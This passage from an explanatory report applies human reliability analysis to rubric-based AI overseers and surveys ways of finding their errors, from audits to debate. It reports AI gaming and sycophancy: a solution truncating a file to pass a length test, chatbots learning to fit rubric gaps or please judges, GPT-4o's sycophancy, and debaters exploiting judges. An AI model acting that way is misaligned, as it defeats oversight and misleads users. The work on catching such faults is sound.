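3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

Misses fall from 20% to 10.4%, or from 2,000 to 1,040. This is a best case because it assumes reviewers err independently, when in fact they share some errors. Suppose all of them overlook the same 10% of bad answers, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20%, but the majority misses 13.1%.

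Running the overseer three times and taking the majority verdict works even better against its random errors. If those errors are independent across runs, the majority misses only 0.26% of the bad answers, so 300 misses become 26. But if the rubric omits drug combinations, all three runs pass all 2,000 of those answers, and total misses fall only from 2,240 to about 2,021. A company that measured only how often its runs agreed would see a great improvement and could easily conclude it had dealt with the problem.

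If the rubric omits a class of errors that contains a fraction c of the bad answers, no number of runs under that rubric can bring the miss rate below c. Using a different judge model for each run does not change this limit, and judge models tend to share errors even where the rubric is sound. A company can get below the limit only by having a person or system judge the answers by a different standard.

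### When training moves bad answers into the gap

The calculation so far assumes that the share of bad answers in the omitted class stays fixed at one fifth. Training the chatbot on the overseer's scores can raise that share, because the scores penalize only the faults the rubric covers.

Suppose that training leaves the number of bad answers at 10,000 but moves 9,000 of them into the omitted class. If the omission survives, the overseer misses all 9,000 and 3% of the other 1,000, for a total of 9,030. Under high dependence, the expected number is

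0.82 × 300 + 0.18 × 9,030 ≈ 1,871,

which is nearly as many as the human reviewers' 2,000. With an independent checker it would be about 824. Before training, independence saved 233 expected misses. It now saves more than 1,000, so a company that plans to train on a rubric has much more reason to pay for a separate check of it.

The chance of a surviving omission at which the overseer becomes worse than the reviewers also changes. For B bad answers, human miss rate h, random miss rate r for the overseer, and C bad answers in the omitted class, that probability is

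q = B(h − r) ÷ [C(1 − r)].

The break-even probability falls from 0.88 when C is 2,000 to 0.19 when C is 9,000. The assumed probability under high dependence is 0.18, so a slightly less careful author would push it above 0.19 and reverse the result.

This comparison favors human reviewers in one respect, because it keeps their miss rate at 20%. A model trained on human verdicts can also learn what people overlook, as OpenAI found when users' approval helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. If training put 9,000 of the bad answers into a form that reviewers miss half the time, and reviewers still missed 20% of the rest, they would miss 4,700 in total. However, reviewers may learn to recognize a trick that they see hundreds of times, whereas a rubric stays the same until somebody edits it.

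### Where the dependence values came from

The difference between 416 and 649 depends on the figure of one-half for high dependence. Yang and Park report that Swain and Guttmann assigned the values in their equations without a documented technical basis and recommended that others revise them when data became available. Analysts have kept using the same values for more than forty years.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from an experiment in which students operated a simplified nuclear plant simulator. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on it. The students raised the reactor's power from 2% to 50%, and the researchers looked for pairs of actions in which a student who failed at the first also failed at the second. Rearranging the formula above gives the degree of dependence:

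d = (P − k)/(1 − k),

where P is the share of students who failed at the second action among those who had failed at the first.

The paper lists eight pairs of actions, with values of d from about 20% to 100%. All eight values are above THERP's moderate level, and two are 100%. But each value is based on only one or two students who failed at both actions. A pair in which no student failed at both would get a value of zero, and the paper lists no such pairs.

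The estimates also depend heavily on k. Yang and Park reasoned that earlier actions might have affected every action in the experiment, so they couldn't measure k directly. They took 0.001 from SPAR-H, another HRA method, but the students failed far more often than once in a thousand attempts. For one pair of actions, a k of 0.001 gives a dependence of 53%. The students failed at the second action in that pair about a third of the time overall, and using a third for k instead lowers d to about 30%. That is probably too low, since the overall rate includes some dependence.

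The same student also performed both actions. Weaker students will fail at more actions, so failures will be correlated even if one doesn't cause the other. The study is therefore better evidence about repeated errors by one person than about a second person who checks a rubric. Yang and Park call the study preliminary and are collecting more data.

They found lower dependence when the two actions took place in different windows of the control screen, which they interpret as a weaker link through the shared interface. By analogy, a checker who works from the author's document may be more likely to share the author's oversights than one who starts from a set of bad answers. However, dependence was higher when the actions called for different kinds of thinking, possibly because they were successive stages of one job. Analysts therefore cannot assume that two tasks are independent just because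 they differ.

Evidence from professional crews suggests the opposite. In a 2014 report on the International HRA Empirical Study, the NRC describes a simulated loss of the water that removes heat from a reactor. Some crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry. Analysts using THERP's dependence model expected many of these crews to fail again, but all of them started the cooling before the core would have been damaged. By then the situation had changed, and the crews had new information.

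The report recommends paying more attention to such changes and less to whether two tasks involve the same crew, procedure or location. The NRC has since developed a dependence model based on how the first failure affects the context of later actions. For a rubric, this suggests that the original omission should have less influence on a colleague who later sees complaints about answers that passed than on one who rereads the document, because the complaints are new evidence.

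### How well HRA predicts error

Researchers have tested some HRA methods against known error rates. In a 1997 comparison by Barry Kirwan and colleagues, which HSE describes, thirty practitioners each estimated the error probabilities for thirty tasks without being told the true values. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a method called JHEDI. Estimates correlated significantly with the true values for all three methods, and no method clearly outperformed the others.

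*Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, a study of medication errors, reports that the precision of the estimates in Kirwan's test ranged from 60% to 87% and averaged 72%. In such tests, an estimate usually counts as precise if it is within a factor of ten of the true value. By that measure, more than a quarter of the estimates were over ten times too high or too low. Estimates this rough may be good enough to tell a dangerous task from a safe one, but they are a poor basis for choosing between an overseer with 1,871 expected misses and reviewers with 2,000.

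The International HRA Empirical Study was a harder test because analysts had to predict how real crews would handle whole emergencies. Fourteen licensed crews worked through scenarios in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway, and thirteen teams of analysts made fourteen sets of predictions about fifteen possible failures. The assessors finished reviewing the predictions before they saw the crews' results.

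Small changes in a scenario made a large difference to how crews performed. When a tube burst in a steam generator, all fourteen crews identified and isolated the damaged generator as required. When the radiation indicators that normally point to it had also failed, seven of the fourteen did not. Several analyses underestimated the probability of error on the hardest tasks, such as this one. Some analysts had neglected the thinking the task required, while others had listed the right difficulties but hadn't raised their estimates to match.

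The methods also gave very different estimates for the same failure, and many ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low. This matters for screening, a common shortcut in which analysts use deliberately pessimistic estimates to decide which tasks they can ignore. The NRC's report concludes that all of the methods may be unsuitable for producing such safe upper limits.

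A second study in an American simulator, also supported by the NRC, largely agreed with these findings. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, which discusses the Halden results, describes the spread between calculated and experimental results as close to "three digits", which seems to mean a factor of nearly a thousand.

HRA did better at describing how people would fail. Analysts who worked out specific ways a crew could go wrong often anticipated what the crews did, though their probabilities were not necessarily more accurate. An analyst's list of plausible mistakes can therefore be useful to a company even if it doesn't trust the probabilities.

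Specialists do not claim much more than this. In *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) think analysts can identify conditions that make errors likely and give reasonable probabilities, but they say the field has too little relevant experience to calibrate those probabilities. In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) still list scarce data and reliance on expert judgment among the field's main limitations.

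Forester and colleagues compare an error probability to the chance of heads in a coin flip, which describes many flips but does not predict the next one. This is reassuring for a regulator who oversees thousands of operator actions, but less so for a company with a single rubric, because the rubric either has the omission or doesn't, and all the verdicts depend on which is true.

Errors in the inputs do not always affect the decision. Suppose the author's 0.3 chance of an omission could be ten times too high, or so much too low that an omission is certain. Under high dependence, the results are:

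| Author's chance of omission | Expected misses before training | Expected misses after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.03 | 335 | 457 |
| 0.3 | 649 | 1,871 |
| 1 | 1,464 | 5,538 |

If the human reviewers miss 2,000 bad answers, the overseer misses fewer in every row before training. After training, it could miss less than a quarter as many as the reviewers or nearly three times as many. In this example, the uncertainty in HRA is therefore tolerable if the overseer simply replaces the reviewers, but too large once the chatbot learns from the verdicts.

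### Whether HRA covers people who write rubrics

The validation studies concern people who operate equipment. Writing a rubric is closer to design, and HRA deals with design mostly as a cause of other people's errors. For example, the final version of Swain and Guttmann's handbook is meant to help users recognize equipment and written procedures likely to mislead operators. An analyst could use it to estimate how often operators misread a confusing gauge, which is a different problem from estimating how often engineers design one.

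The same emphasis appears in NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005). It has chapters on errors before an accident begins, errors in responding to it, and errors of commission, in which someone does something wrong instead of leaving something out, but none on errors by designers. HSE adds that the older methods, including THERP, focus on practiced skills and rule-following, and that critics fault them for neglecting context and organizational influences.

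Analysts do find designers' errors when they look back at events. Kelly and Boring list 19 latent design deficiencies and 18 latent cases of inadequate procedures among the 37 nuclear events discussed earlier. But an analyst can't turn these counts into probabilities without knowing how many designs and procedures were sound.

HRA fits some tooling errors better. Analysts routinely estimate the chance that maintenance staff will leave a valve in the wrong position, so that a safety system is unavailable when an accident begins. An engineer who forgets to reconnect an overseer's filter after an update makes a similar slip. The step is known in advance, it can go on a checklist, and another person can check that it was done. The handbook's figures may still be wrong for software, but they describe the same sort of failure.

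If the example used the handbook's 0.003 chance of leaving out an intended item instead of 0.3, it would give 303 expected misses before training under high dependence, hardly more than the 300 from random error. That result would be falsely reassuring, because the 0.003 figure does not cover faults that the author never thought of.

The identification step has a deeper difficulty, because a rubric's author can add any missing class that the analyst names. The omissions that remain will mostly be ones that neither of them thought of, so the event tree has a branch for a mistake that nobody can describe. An analyst can assign it a probability only by looking at how often similar authors have left out something important.

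A company could use its own records to estimate how often its rubrics omit a whole class of serious faults. If 6 of its last 20 rubrics turned out to have such a gap after they went into use, the estimate would be 0.3, but with so few rubrics the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.52. With high dependence and a chatbot trained on the verdicts, expected misses would range from about 1,100 to 3,000, so the company still couldn't tell whether the overseer was better than reviewers who miss 2,000. The estimate would also be too low if some of the other 14 rubrics had undiscovered gaps, or if the records counted only omissions that a checker had already missed. If the records counted only those, 0.3 would be the chance that an omission occurs and gets past the checker, and multiplying it by 0.6 would count the checker twice.

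Without a trustworthy probability, the break-even formula is more useful than a forecast. It gives the probability of a surviving omission above which the company would be better off with its reviewers. In the example, the company can adopt the overseer as a checker unless it thinks such an omission is almost certain. Before using the same overseer for training, it would need good grounds for believing the probability is below about 19%, and THERP's tables cannot provide them.

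## Finding and correcting errors in the overseer

A company that needs less than a 19% chance of an omission surviving has to look for omissions in its own overseer. No single check covers all of the rubric, the judge model and the code. The table lists six checks in the order a team would usually run them, starting with the one that needs no working software.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
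|---|---|---|
| A second person derives criteria from the purpose | Criteria the author left out | Faults that neither person thought of, and all errors in the code |
| The overseer scores answers of known quality | Bad weights, loose wording, a weak judge model | Faults that none of the test answers contains |
| Someone reads random samples of the grader's input | Missing or extra text | Rare faults, and wrong scores calculated from the right input |
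| An engineer changes one field and scores the case again | Fields that affect the score by mistake, or fail to affect it | Small effects, and fields nobody thinks of changing |
| An AI system audits the rubric and tests | Contradictions between instructions, reference answers and code | Mistakes that all of these share |
| People rate a random sample of answers in use | The average error from any cause | Rare faults, and errors that the raters share |

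### Reviewing the specification before building anything

HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* describes the evidence that the regulator's assessors look for in safety reports on the control systems of hazardous sites. This evidence includes a record of the safety requirements, the results of hazard studies, and reports on testing and validation. HSE has good reason to ask for these records, since inadequate specification was the most common cause of the incidents it collected.

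An overseer also needs a written requirement that is separate from its rubric. For the health chatbot, the requirement might be that no answer encouraging a dangerous combination of drugs reaches a user. The rubric is one proposed way to meet that requirement. Someone who reviews only the rubric can tell whether its lines are clear, but not whether they are enough to meet the requirement.

The guidance mentions the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant's design, asks how each part could depart from its intended behavior, and works out what would follow. Reviewers of a rubric can similarly ask how a bad answer could meet each criterion and how a good answer could fail it. They would probably reject the criterion "advises the user to ask a doctor before doing anything", because someone would think of an emergency in which the user should act first.

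Reviewers who start from the author's rubric tend to consider only what it covers, so at least one person should work without it. That person receives the requirement, and perhaps a file of recent complaints, and lists the kinds of fault an overseer would have to catch. The team then compares this list with the rubric.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many faults both people missed. Suppose the author's rubric covers 12 kinds of fault, the second person lists 10, and 8 appear in both. The second person found two-thirds of the author's 12. If their 10 are also two-thirds of all the kinds that exist, there are 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations.

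The estimate assumes that the two people searched independently and that every fault was equally easy to think of. Two pharmacists who trained together will think of more of the same faults than strangers would, which makes the estimate too low. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the rubric is complete, but a small overlap is a clear sign that it is incomplete.

The HSE guidance also calls for detailed inspection when an automatic safety system is the only means of reducing a risk. A company should inspect an overseer in the same detail if it alone decides whether a user sees an answer.

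### Testing the rubric on answers of known quality

A team can check whether a rubric ranks good answers above bad ones. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, made this a condition for using a rubric in training. The researchers, from the investment company Vanguard, were training a small model to reword questions so that a search system would find documents containing the answer.

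The researchers collected expert grades for 100 reworded questions. Experts graded each question from 0 to 2 on whether the documents it retrieved answered the original question, and scored it on four criteria, such as whether it kept the user's meaning. The sample deliberately included successes and failures, and plain copies as well as rewordings. A judge model then applied the rubric. The researchers required its scores to rank strong versions above weak ones and to follow the expert grades.

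Bansal and colleagues don't report how closely the scores agreed with the grades. The same 100 cases also supplied examples for the judge prompt, so the test was probably easier than one on entirely new cases. The results after training are better evidence. On separate evaluation questions, the model trained with the rubric got a document containing the answer into the top three results 74.0% of the time. A model trained on search results alone did so 71.9% of the time, the same as leaving the questions unchanged.

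Two judge models from other families, which had a reference answer but not the rubric, also rated the final answers slightly higher, at 0.755 on average compared with 0.743. A rubric that rewarded only a superficial feature would have raised the training score without improving these ratings or the search results.

For a test like this, the choice of bad answers matters more than their number. If every bad answer is short and careless, almost any rubric will rank it below a good one. The earlier rubric for the ibuprofen question would pass such a test, even though it gives 0.7 to a thorough false answer and 0.6 to a short true one. A single pair like that would expose the problem. A team should write at least one pair for each serious kind of fault, with a bad answer that has the fault but is attractive in every other respect.

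If the judge ranks a pair in the wrong order, a person can score the pair by hand using the same rubric. If the order is still wrong, the rubric is at fault. Otherwise, the team should check the judge prompt, the judge model and the code.

Teams also need to hold out some pairs. An author who edits a rubric until it ranks 50 pairs correctly has fitted it to those 50, and can tell whether the edits help elsewhere only by testing the rubric on the held-out pairs.

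### Reading what the grader receives

A rubric can pass all these tests and still fail in use because the code gives the judge model the wrong text. The remedy is to read exactly what the grader received in a random sample of cases, next to the original records. If a fault affects a fraction p of cases, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of cases affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
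|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

The top and bottom rows roughly match the sizes of Anthropic's two errors in exposing the chain of thought to its reward code. Someone reading inputs for an afternoon would almost certainly have found an example of the larger error. A team would have had to read about 30,000 inputs to find an example of the smaller one, which no one is likely to do by hand.

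To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects a fraction p of cases, a team needs to sample roughly 3/p inputs. If the fault doesn't appear in a sample of 100 inputs, the team can say with 95% confidence only that it affects less than about 3% of cases.

These figures hold only if the reader recognizes the fault on seeing it. Someone who doesn't know that the grader shouldn't receive the chain of thought could read all 100 inputs and notice nothing wrong. The reader therefore needs a written list of what the grader should and shouldn't receive.

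Sampling by type of task can make rare faults much easier to find. A programming mistake can affect every case of only one type, and Anthropic's larger error was confined to three types. Suppose a training run has 300 types of task, and the code passes the wrong field in every case of one rare type. Reading one input from each type will find the fault with 300 samples, however few cases that type contributes. The method fails if the team's categories are too broad, or if the fault affects only some cases within a type.

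A program can also search every input for a known fault, as OpenAI's automated scan of past training runs did. This avoids the sampling problem, but the program finds only the faults somebody has programmed it to detect. A person reading a few dozen inputs may notice a missing leaflet, a garbled table or an answer in the wrong language without expecting any of them.

### Changing a field that should not matter

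Someone who reads the input can see that a field reached the grader, but not whether it affected the score. To find out, an engineer replaces the chain of thought in a finished case, leaves the question and answer unchanged, and has the grader score the case again. The replacement should be provocative, such as a passage in which the chatbot plans to cut corners, because even a grader that reads the chain of thought might give two bland passages the same score.

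Judge models sometimes change their verdicts on identical input, so the engineer also has to rerun unchanged cases. Suppose 3% of verdicts change on identical input and 4% change when the chain of thought is different. The engineer would need about 5,300 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish 3.1% from 3%, they would need about 460,000 of each. Redwood Research raised this difficulty about OpenAI's comparison of graders, because an effect too small to measure can still matter over a very large training run.

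The engineer can check whether the field reaches the grader by comparing the grader's input before and after the change, which avoids the noise in the scores. If the two inputs are identical, character for character, the chain of thought can't have influenced the grader's verdict on that case. This takes one comparison per type of task and no statistics. If the field did get through, the company still has to measure scores to find out how much harm it did.

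An engineer can also change something that should matter, such as the bleeding warning at the end of the ibuprofen leaflet, and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the code may have cut off the end of the leaflet, or the judge model may have ignored the warning. Checking the model's input will show which happened.

Neither version tests a field that nobody thinks to change. They also don't test the rubric, because an overseer can respond to all the right fields and still apply a bad standard to them.

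### AI systems as auditors

People can read only a small share of the rubrics, tests and records in a large training run, but an AI system can read them all. Researchers have studied AI auditors mostly on benchmarks, which are a reasonable stand-in for an overseer because a benchmark task also combines written instructions, a standard for correct answers and grading code.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged 25.7% of the tasks as having a major problem, meaning one that should make the task unsolvable. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety and alignment, where grading more often depends on rubrics and judge models.

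People then reviewed a sample of the findings:

| Findings reviewed | Number | Confirmed | Confirmed at least in part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Major problems, 12 well-known benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor problems, same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major problems, SWE-bench Verified, using records of agents' attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The 73% rate is based on only 56 findings, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 83%, and the rate may differ on the other 156 benchmarks. Even so, most of the reported faults seem to be real. A team that edited its rubric after every finding would still make many unnecessary or misdirected changes, so a person should confirm each fault before anyone corrects it.

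A high confirmation rate does not measure how many faults an auditor misses. To measure that, researchers need a list of faults that other people found independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had made such a list when they repaired their tasks. Wang and colleagues' auditor, this time using Claude Opus 4.6, found 14 of the 21 faults on the list, or 17 counting partial matches.

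Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, ran a similar test on 50 bioinformatics tasks. Experts had already revised 17 of the tasks, correcting 24 faults. The best single model found 13 of the 24, and combining five models raised the total to 20. If the models had missed faults independently, their individual detection rates imply a combined total of about 23, so they evidently tended to miss some of the same faults.

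The five models cost less than $15 to run and produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Of these, 272 did not match any of the experts' corrections. The researchers sorted through the 272 in under an hour and identified five more probable faults. For a company, finding five probable faults that earlier reviewers had missed is well worth an hour of an expert's time.

The same system found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks that nine subject experts had helped check, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions required the model to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading code checked for the drugs' names. The instructions and the code each looked reasonable alone, so a reviewer would have had to compare them to see the contradiction.

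*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited models' solutions instead of the tasks. An AI system examined each solution that had passed a benchmark's tests, looked for requirements the solution might have broken, and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the model's solution failed it, and a second AI system agreed that the instructions required the behavior being tested.

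By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%) did not do what the task required. In one, the model had cut the end off a compressed file to make it shorter. The file was no longer valid, but the official test checked only its length.

The study also shows how much an auditor gains from seeing actual work. In a cheaper version, tests that the AI system wrote before seeing any solutions caught 13.4% of the solutions that the full audit rejected. After it also examined a few solutions for each task, it caught 72.4%. The practitioners whom Shankar and colleagues studied also worked out some of their criteria only while grading outputs. A company should therefore repeat its audit once the overseer has judged real answers, even if the review before launch was careful.

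### Combining human and AI ratings in use

After launch, the company needs to know how often the overseer is wrong on real traffic. Many teams collect human ratings once, show that the overseer agrees with them, and then rely on the overseer alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* proposes that people keep rating a random sample, and that the team use those ratings to correct the AI's average. When every answer has the same chance of selection, the estimate is

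average AI rating of all answers + average of (human rating − AI rating) in the sample.

Suppose the overseer passes 90% of 10,000 answers, and people rate a random sample of 200 of the 10,000. The overseer passed 15 answers in the sample that people failed, and failed 3 that people passed. Its pass rate in the sample was therefore too high by 12 out of 200, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 90% gives an estimate that 84% of the 10,000 answers are good, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 88%.

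If people passed 170 of the 200 answers, the human ratings alone would give an estimate of 85%, give or take about 5 points instead of 4. The AI ratings help because they show how the sample differs from the rest. The overseer passed 91% of the sampled answers and 90% overall, so the sample happened to be slightly better than average.

The estimate is valid even if the overseer is inaccurate. If the overseer passed every answer, the average difference between its ratings and the human ratings would be large, and the correction would remove that difference. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it is valid if the team knows either how AI ratings predict human ratings or how likely each answer was to enter the sample. The team always knows the second because it chose the sample itself.

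Better AI ratings reduce the number of human ratings needed. Let n* be the number that would be enough without any help from AI, N the number of AI ratings, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. The number of human ratings needed is then

n = N ÷ [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²)].

If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, a team with 2,000 AI ratings needs only 65 human ones. With an R² of 0.3 it needs 145, and with an R² of zero it needs all 200. However many AI ratings the team adds, the number of human ratings it needs, n, never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 when R² is 0.7.

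Teams can manage with even fewer human ratings by concentrating them where the overseer predicts them poorly. In one example in the paper, 1,000 answers fall into two equal groups, and the overseer predicts human ratings with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The plan that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. A plan with 150 in the first group needs 195 in total for the same precision. When answers have different chances of being selected for human rating, teams must weight each difference between the human and AI ratings by the inverse of that answer's chance of selection.

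A team has to estimate R² from a pilot study. If the pilot overstates R², the result will be less precise than planned. R² may also fall after launch if the chatbot trains on the overseer's scores, because the chatbot can learn to write answers that get high scores from the overseer but not from people. The team can watch for this by recalculating R² from each month's human ratings.

An accurate average can also hide a serious fault. If dangerous drug combinations come up in 0.5% of answers, a sample of 200 will contain about one, so the company has to sample that subject separately to learn how well the overseer handles it.

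Raters need the original answer and the whole leaflet, or they will repeat any error in what the overseer received. They should rate each answer before seeing the overseer's rating, since Dong and colleagues' experts agreed more with one another after seeing the AI's scores. The team should sample from the chatbot's own record of conversations, because the overseer's log leaves out any conversation that bypassed the overseer, as conversations by Anthropic's contractors bypassed the company's filters.

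### When a second check repeats the first one's mistake

Every auditor needs its own specification, which can also be wrong. This applies to the definition of a major problem given to Wang and colleagues' auditor and to the instructions for the people who rate a monthly sample. Anyone hired to check those instructions would need instructions too.

This regress would be fatal only if each check had to be perfect. A second check is useful if it tends to fail on different cases from the first. Under THERP's model of dependence, making a checker more independent of the author can help more than finding a more careful one.

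The most reliable way to make two checks independent is to give them different information. Wang and colleagues audited some benchmarks twice, once from the task files alone and once with records of agents' attempts. On average, the audit of the files alone found only 53% of the major problems found with the records. Some faults, such as a change in the computer environment, become visible only when a program runs.

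A different author helps because people find it hard to see their own assumptions. In one of the bioinformatics tasks, the reference program dropped two samples from the data, but the instructions did not mention this. All five models reported the omission, but the experts who revised the tasks had not. Tu and colleagues suggest that the program's author knew a good reason for dropping the samples and did not realize that a reader wouldn't. But experts also corrected an ambiguous definition of a ratio that none of the models noticed.

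Using a different method, such as running a program instead of reading it, can also help, but the new method may still depend on an old mistake. For example, Yao and colleagues discard any new test that the reference solution fails. If the reference solution lacks something the instructions require, the auditor will discard a valid test and approve every solution with the same defect.

Their rule for unclear instructions has a similar weakness. When more than half of the models skip a requirement that the instructions only imply, the auditor classifies the omission as a flaw in the instructions and doesn't count it against the solutions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may all misread a task in the same way, in which case the rule leaves a real error uncounted.

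Auditors can also make common-cause errors. The cheaper version of the system applies a test written for one solution to every other solution of the same task, so one questionable test can lead to dozens of rejections. This version rejected 1,863 solutions, and the full audit agreed on only 49.2% of them. That percentage measures agreement between two AI audits, not the accuracy of either.

The regress ends most securely in an observation that doesn't depend on anyone's rubric, such as whether a search found the document or a file opens. A health chatbot has few such observations, and they come late, such as when a pharmacist reports a patient with a bleed. Until then, the last check is someone's judgment of what the company wanted, and the best the company can do is get that judgment from people who didn't write the rubric.

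### Controlling changes

Changes after commissioning caused a fifth of the incidents in HSE's collection, so a company also needs rules for changing an overseer already in use. At a minimum, it should store the version of the rubric, prompt, judge model and code with every verdict. If someone later finds an error in any of these, the team can identify the verdicts it affected and rerun them. Without this record, the company largely loses the main advantage of automation, the ability to correct an error once for every case.

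Someone other than the person proposing a change should review it, even when the change is a correction. One of the expert revisions in Tu and colleagues' study required models to give a result as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the judge model already accepted both. That was probably harmless, but a similarly unnecessary rule in a medical rubric could cause good answers to fail.

Before releasing the new version, the team should run it on the answers of known quality and on a large set of stored cases, and check which verdicts change. Suppose the team corrects the chest-pain criterion and reruns 10,000 cases, and 130 verdicts change, 90 about emergencies and 40 about skin cream. The new wording may have had an unintended effect on the skin cream cases. Some of those 40 changes may also be ordinary variation, so the team should run the old version twice and count how many verdicts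 differ between runs. When several changes are released together, the team has to test the combination, since each of the changes behind GPT-4o's sycophancy had looked beneficial on its own.

Changes that nobody on the team makes are the hardest to control. A supplier may update the judge model, the medical guideline may change, or users may start asking about a new drug. Bansal and colleagues advise retesting a rubric when its subject, document collection or panel of experts changes, and having experts grade new cases periodically even if none of these has changed. To follow this advice, a team has to make one named person responsible for noticing such changes.

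The team should also add the answer that exposed each confirmed fault to the set of known answers. A later edit that brings the fault back will then fail the test before it reaches a user.

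## Where human error would sit in scalable oversight proposals

All the checks described so far eventually depend on a person who can recognize a bad answer. Scalable oversight is meant for work where nobody can do that reliably, such as a very long proof or a plan for testing whether another AI system is safe. The main proposals give people an easier job, such as writing principles, judging an argument between two AIs or labeling simpler cases, but people can still make mistakes at it.

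Researchers can't test these proposals on work that nobody can check, because they would have no correct answers to compare with the results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute, called sandwiching. A non-expert supervises a capable AI system on a task that an expert can also do, and the researchers compare the outcome with the expert's answers. If those answers are wrong, the comparison can make a bad method of supervision look good.

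### Constitutions and model specifications

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model judge harmfulness from written principles. They first had a model answer harmful requests, criticize its answers using a principle and rewrite them, and then trained it on the rewritten versions. Next, the model produced pairs of answers, and a judge model picked the better one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers used those choices to train another model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but instead of judging which ones were harmful, they wrote the principles.

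If each of the 16 principles comes up equally often, a bad one affects one comparison in 16, and the others may partly counteract it. A fault shared by all the principles can affect every comparison. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models became preachy and padded their answers with stock reassurances, so they rewrote some of the principles to discourage this. They could see the problem by reading the answers. If the principles had favored subtly wrong proofs, the problem would have been much harder to notice.

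The newest documents of this kind rely less on rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, generally favors "good values and judgment over strict rules" but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic explains the reasons for its rules and wants its model, Claude, to understand those reasons well enough to construct the rules itself and to act well in situations that no rule covers.

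OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, groups its guidance for models under five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. OpenAI also wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also dropped much of its detailed style guidance and added advice on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want.

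Explaining the reasons for a specification's rules can reduce the harm from errors in them. For example, a criterion might say that an answer should tell the user to ask a doctor before doing anything. A model given the purpose of this criterion, which is to get people proper medical care, can infer that someone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance instead. Human reviewers often made such exceptions without instructions, so including the reasons may restore an ability that automation had removed. But the model may also work around a bad rule quietly, as reviewers could, so that nobody complains about the rule and it stays in the document.

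More verdicts then depend on how the model interprets the document. Suppose the user on a blood thinner knows the risk of bleeding but still asks what dose of ibuprofen to take. The model has to weigh human agency against harm minimization, and it gives the dose. Whether this is an error, and whose error it is, depends on what careful people would decide from the same document.

Giving reasons therefore probably reduces specification error and shifts part of the remaining risk to the model. To find out whether total error falls, a company could train one model on rules alone and another on the same rules with reasons, then compare them on cases the rule writers had not foreseen.

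Errors of interpretation are harder to correct than bad rules, because there may be no wrong line to edit. The overseer can also miss them. If a company trains its chatbot on the same document it uses to instruct the judge model, both models may misinterpret it in the same way.

People still choose the examples that show a model how to apply the values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. For instance, all five values would rule out a health chatbot recommending a fatal dose, so that example would not help the chatbot decide how to respond to an adult who accepts a moderate risk. Mowshowitz also considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so where errors occur may have changed less than the new structure suggests.

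A company can look for these errors by writing hard cases in which the values conflict and having several people decide them before seeing the model's decisions. If the people disagree with each other, that suggests the document is unclear. If they agree but the model's answer is different, that suggests a misreading.

### Debate and the judge's blind spots

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each debater has an incentive to find the flaw in the other's case, and people no longer have to check all of the work. A reviewer of the ibuprofen answer wouldn't need to read the leaflet, because the opposing AI would quote the warning at the end of it.

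Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood in front of the judge being used. The judge's systematic errors are the main danger, since debaters can learn to exploit them.

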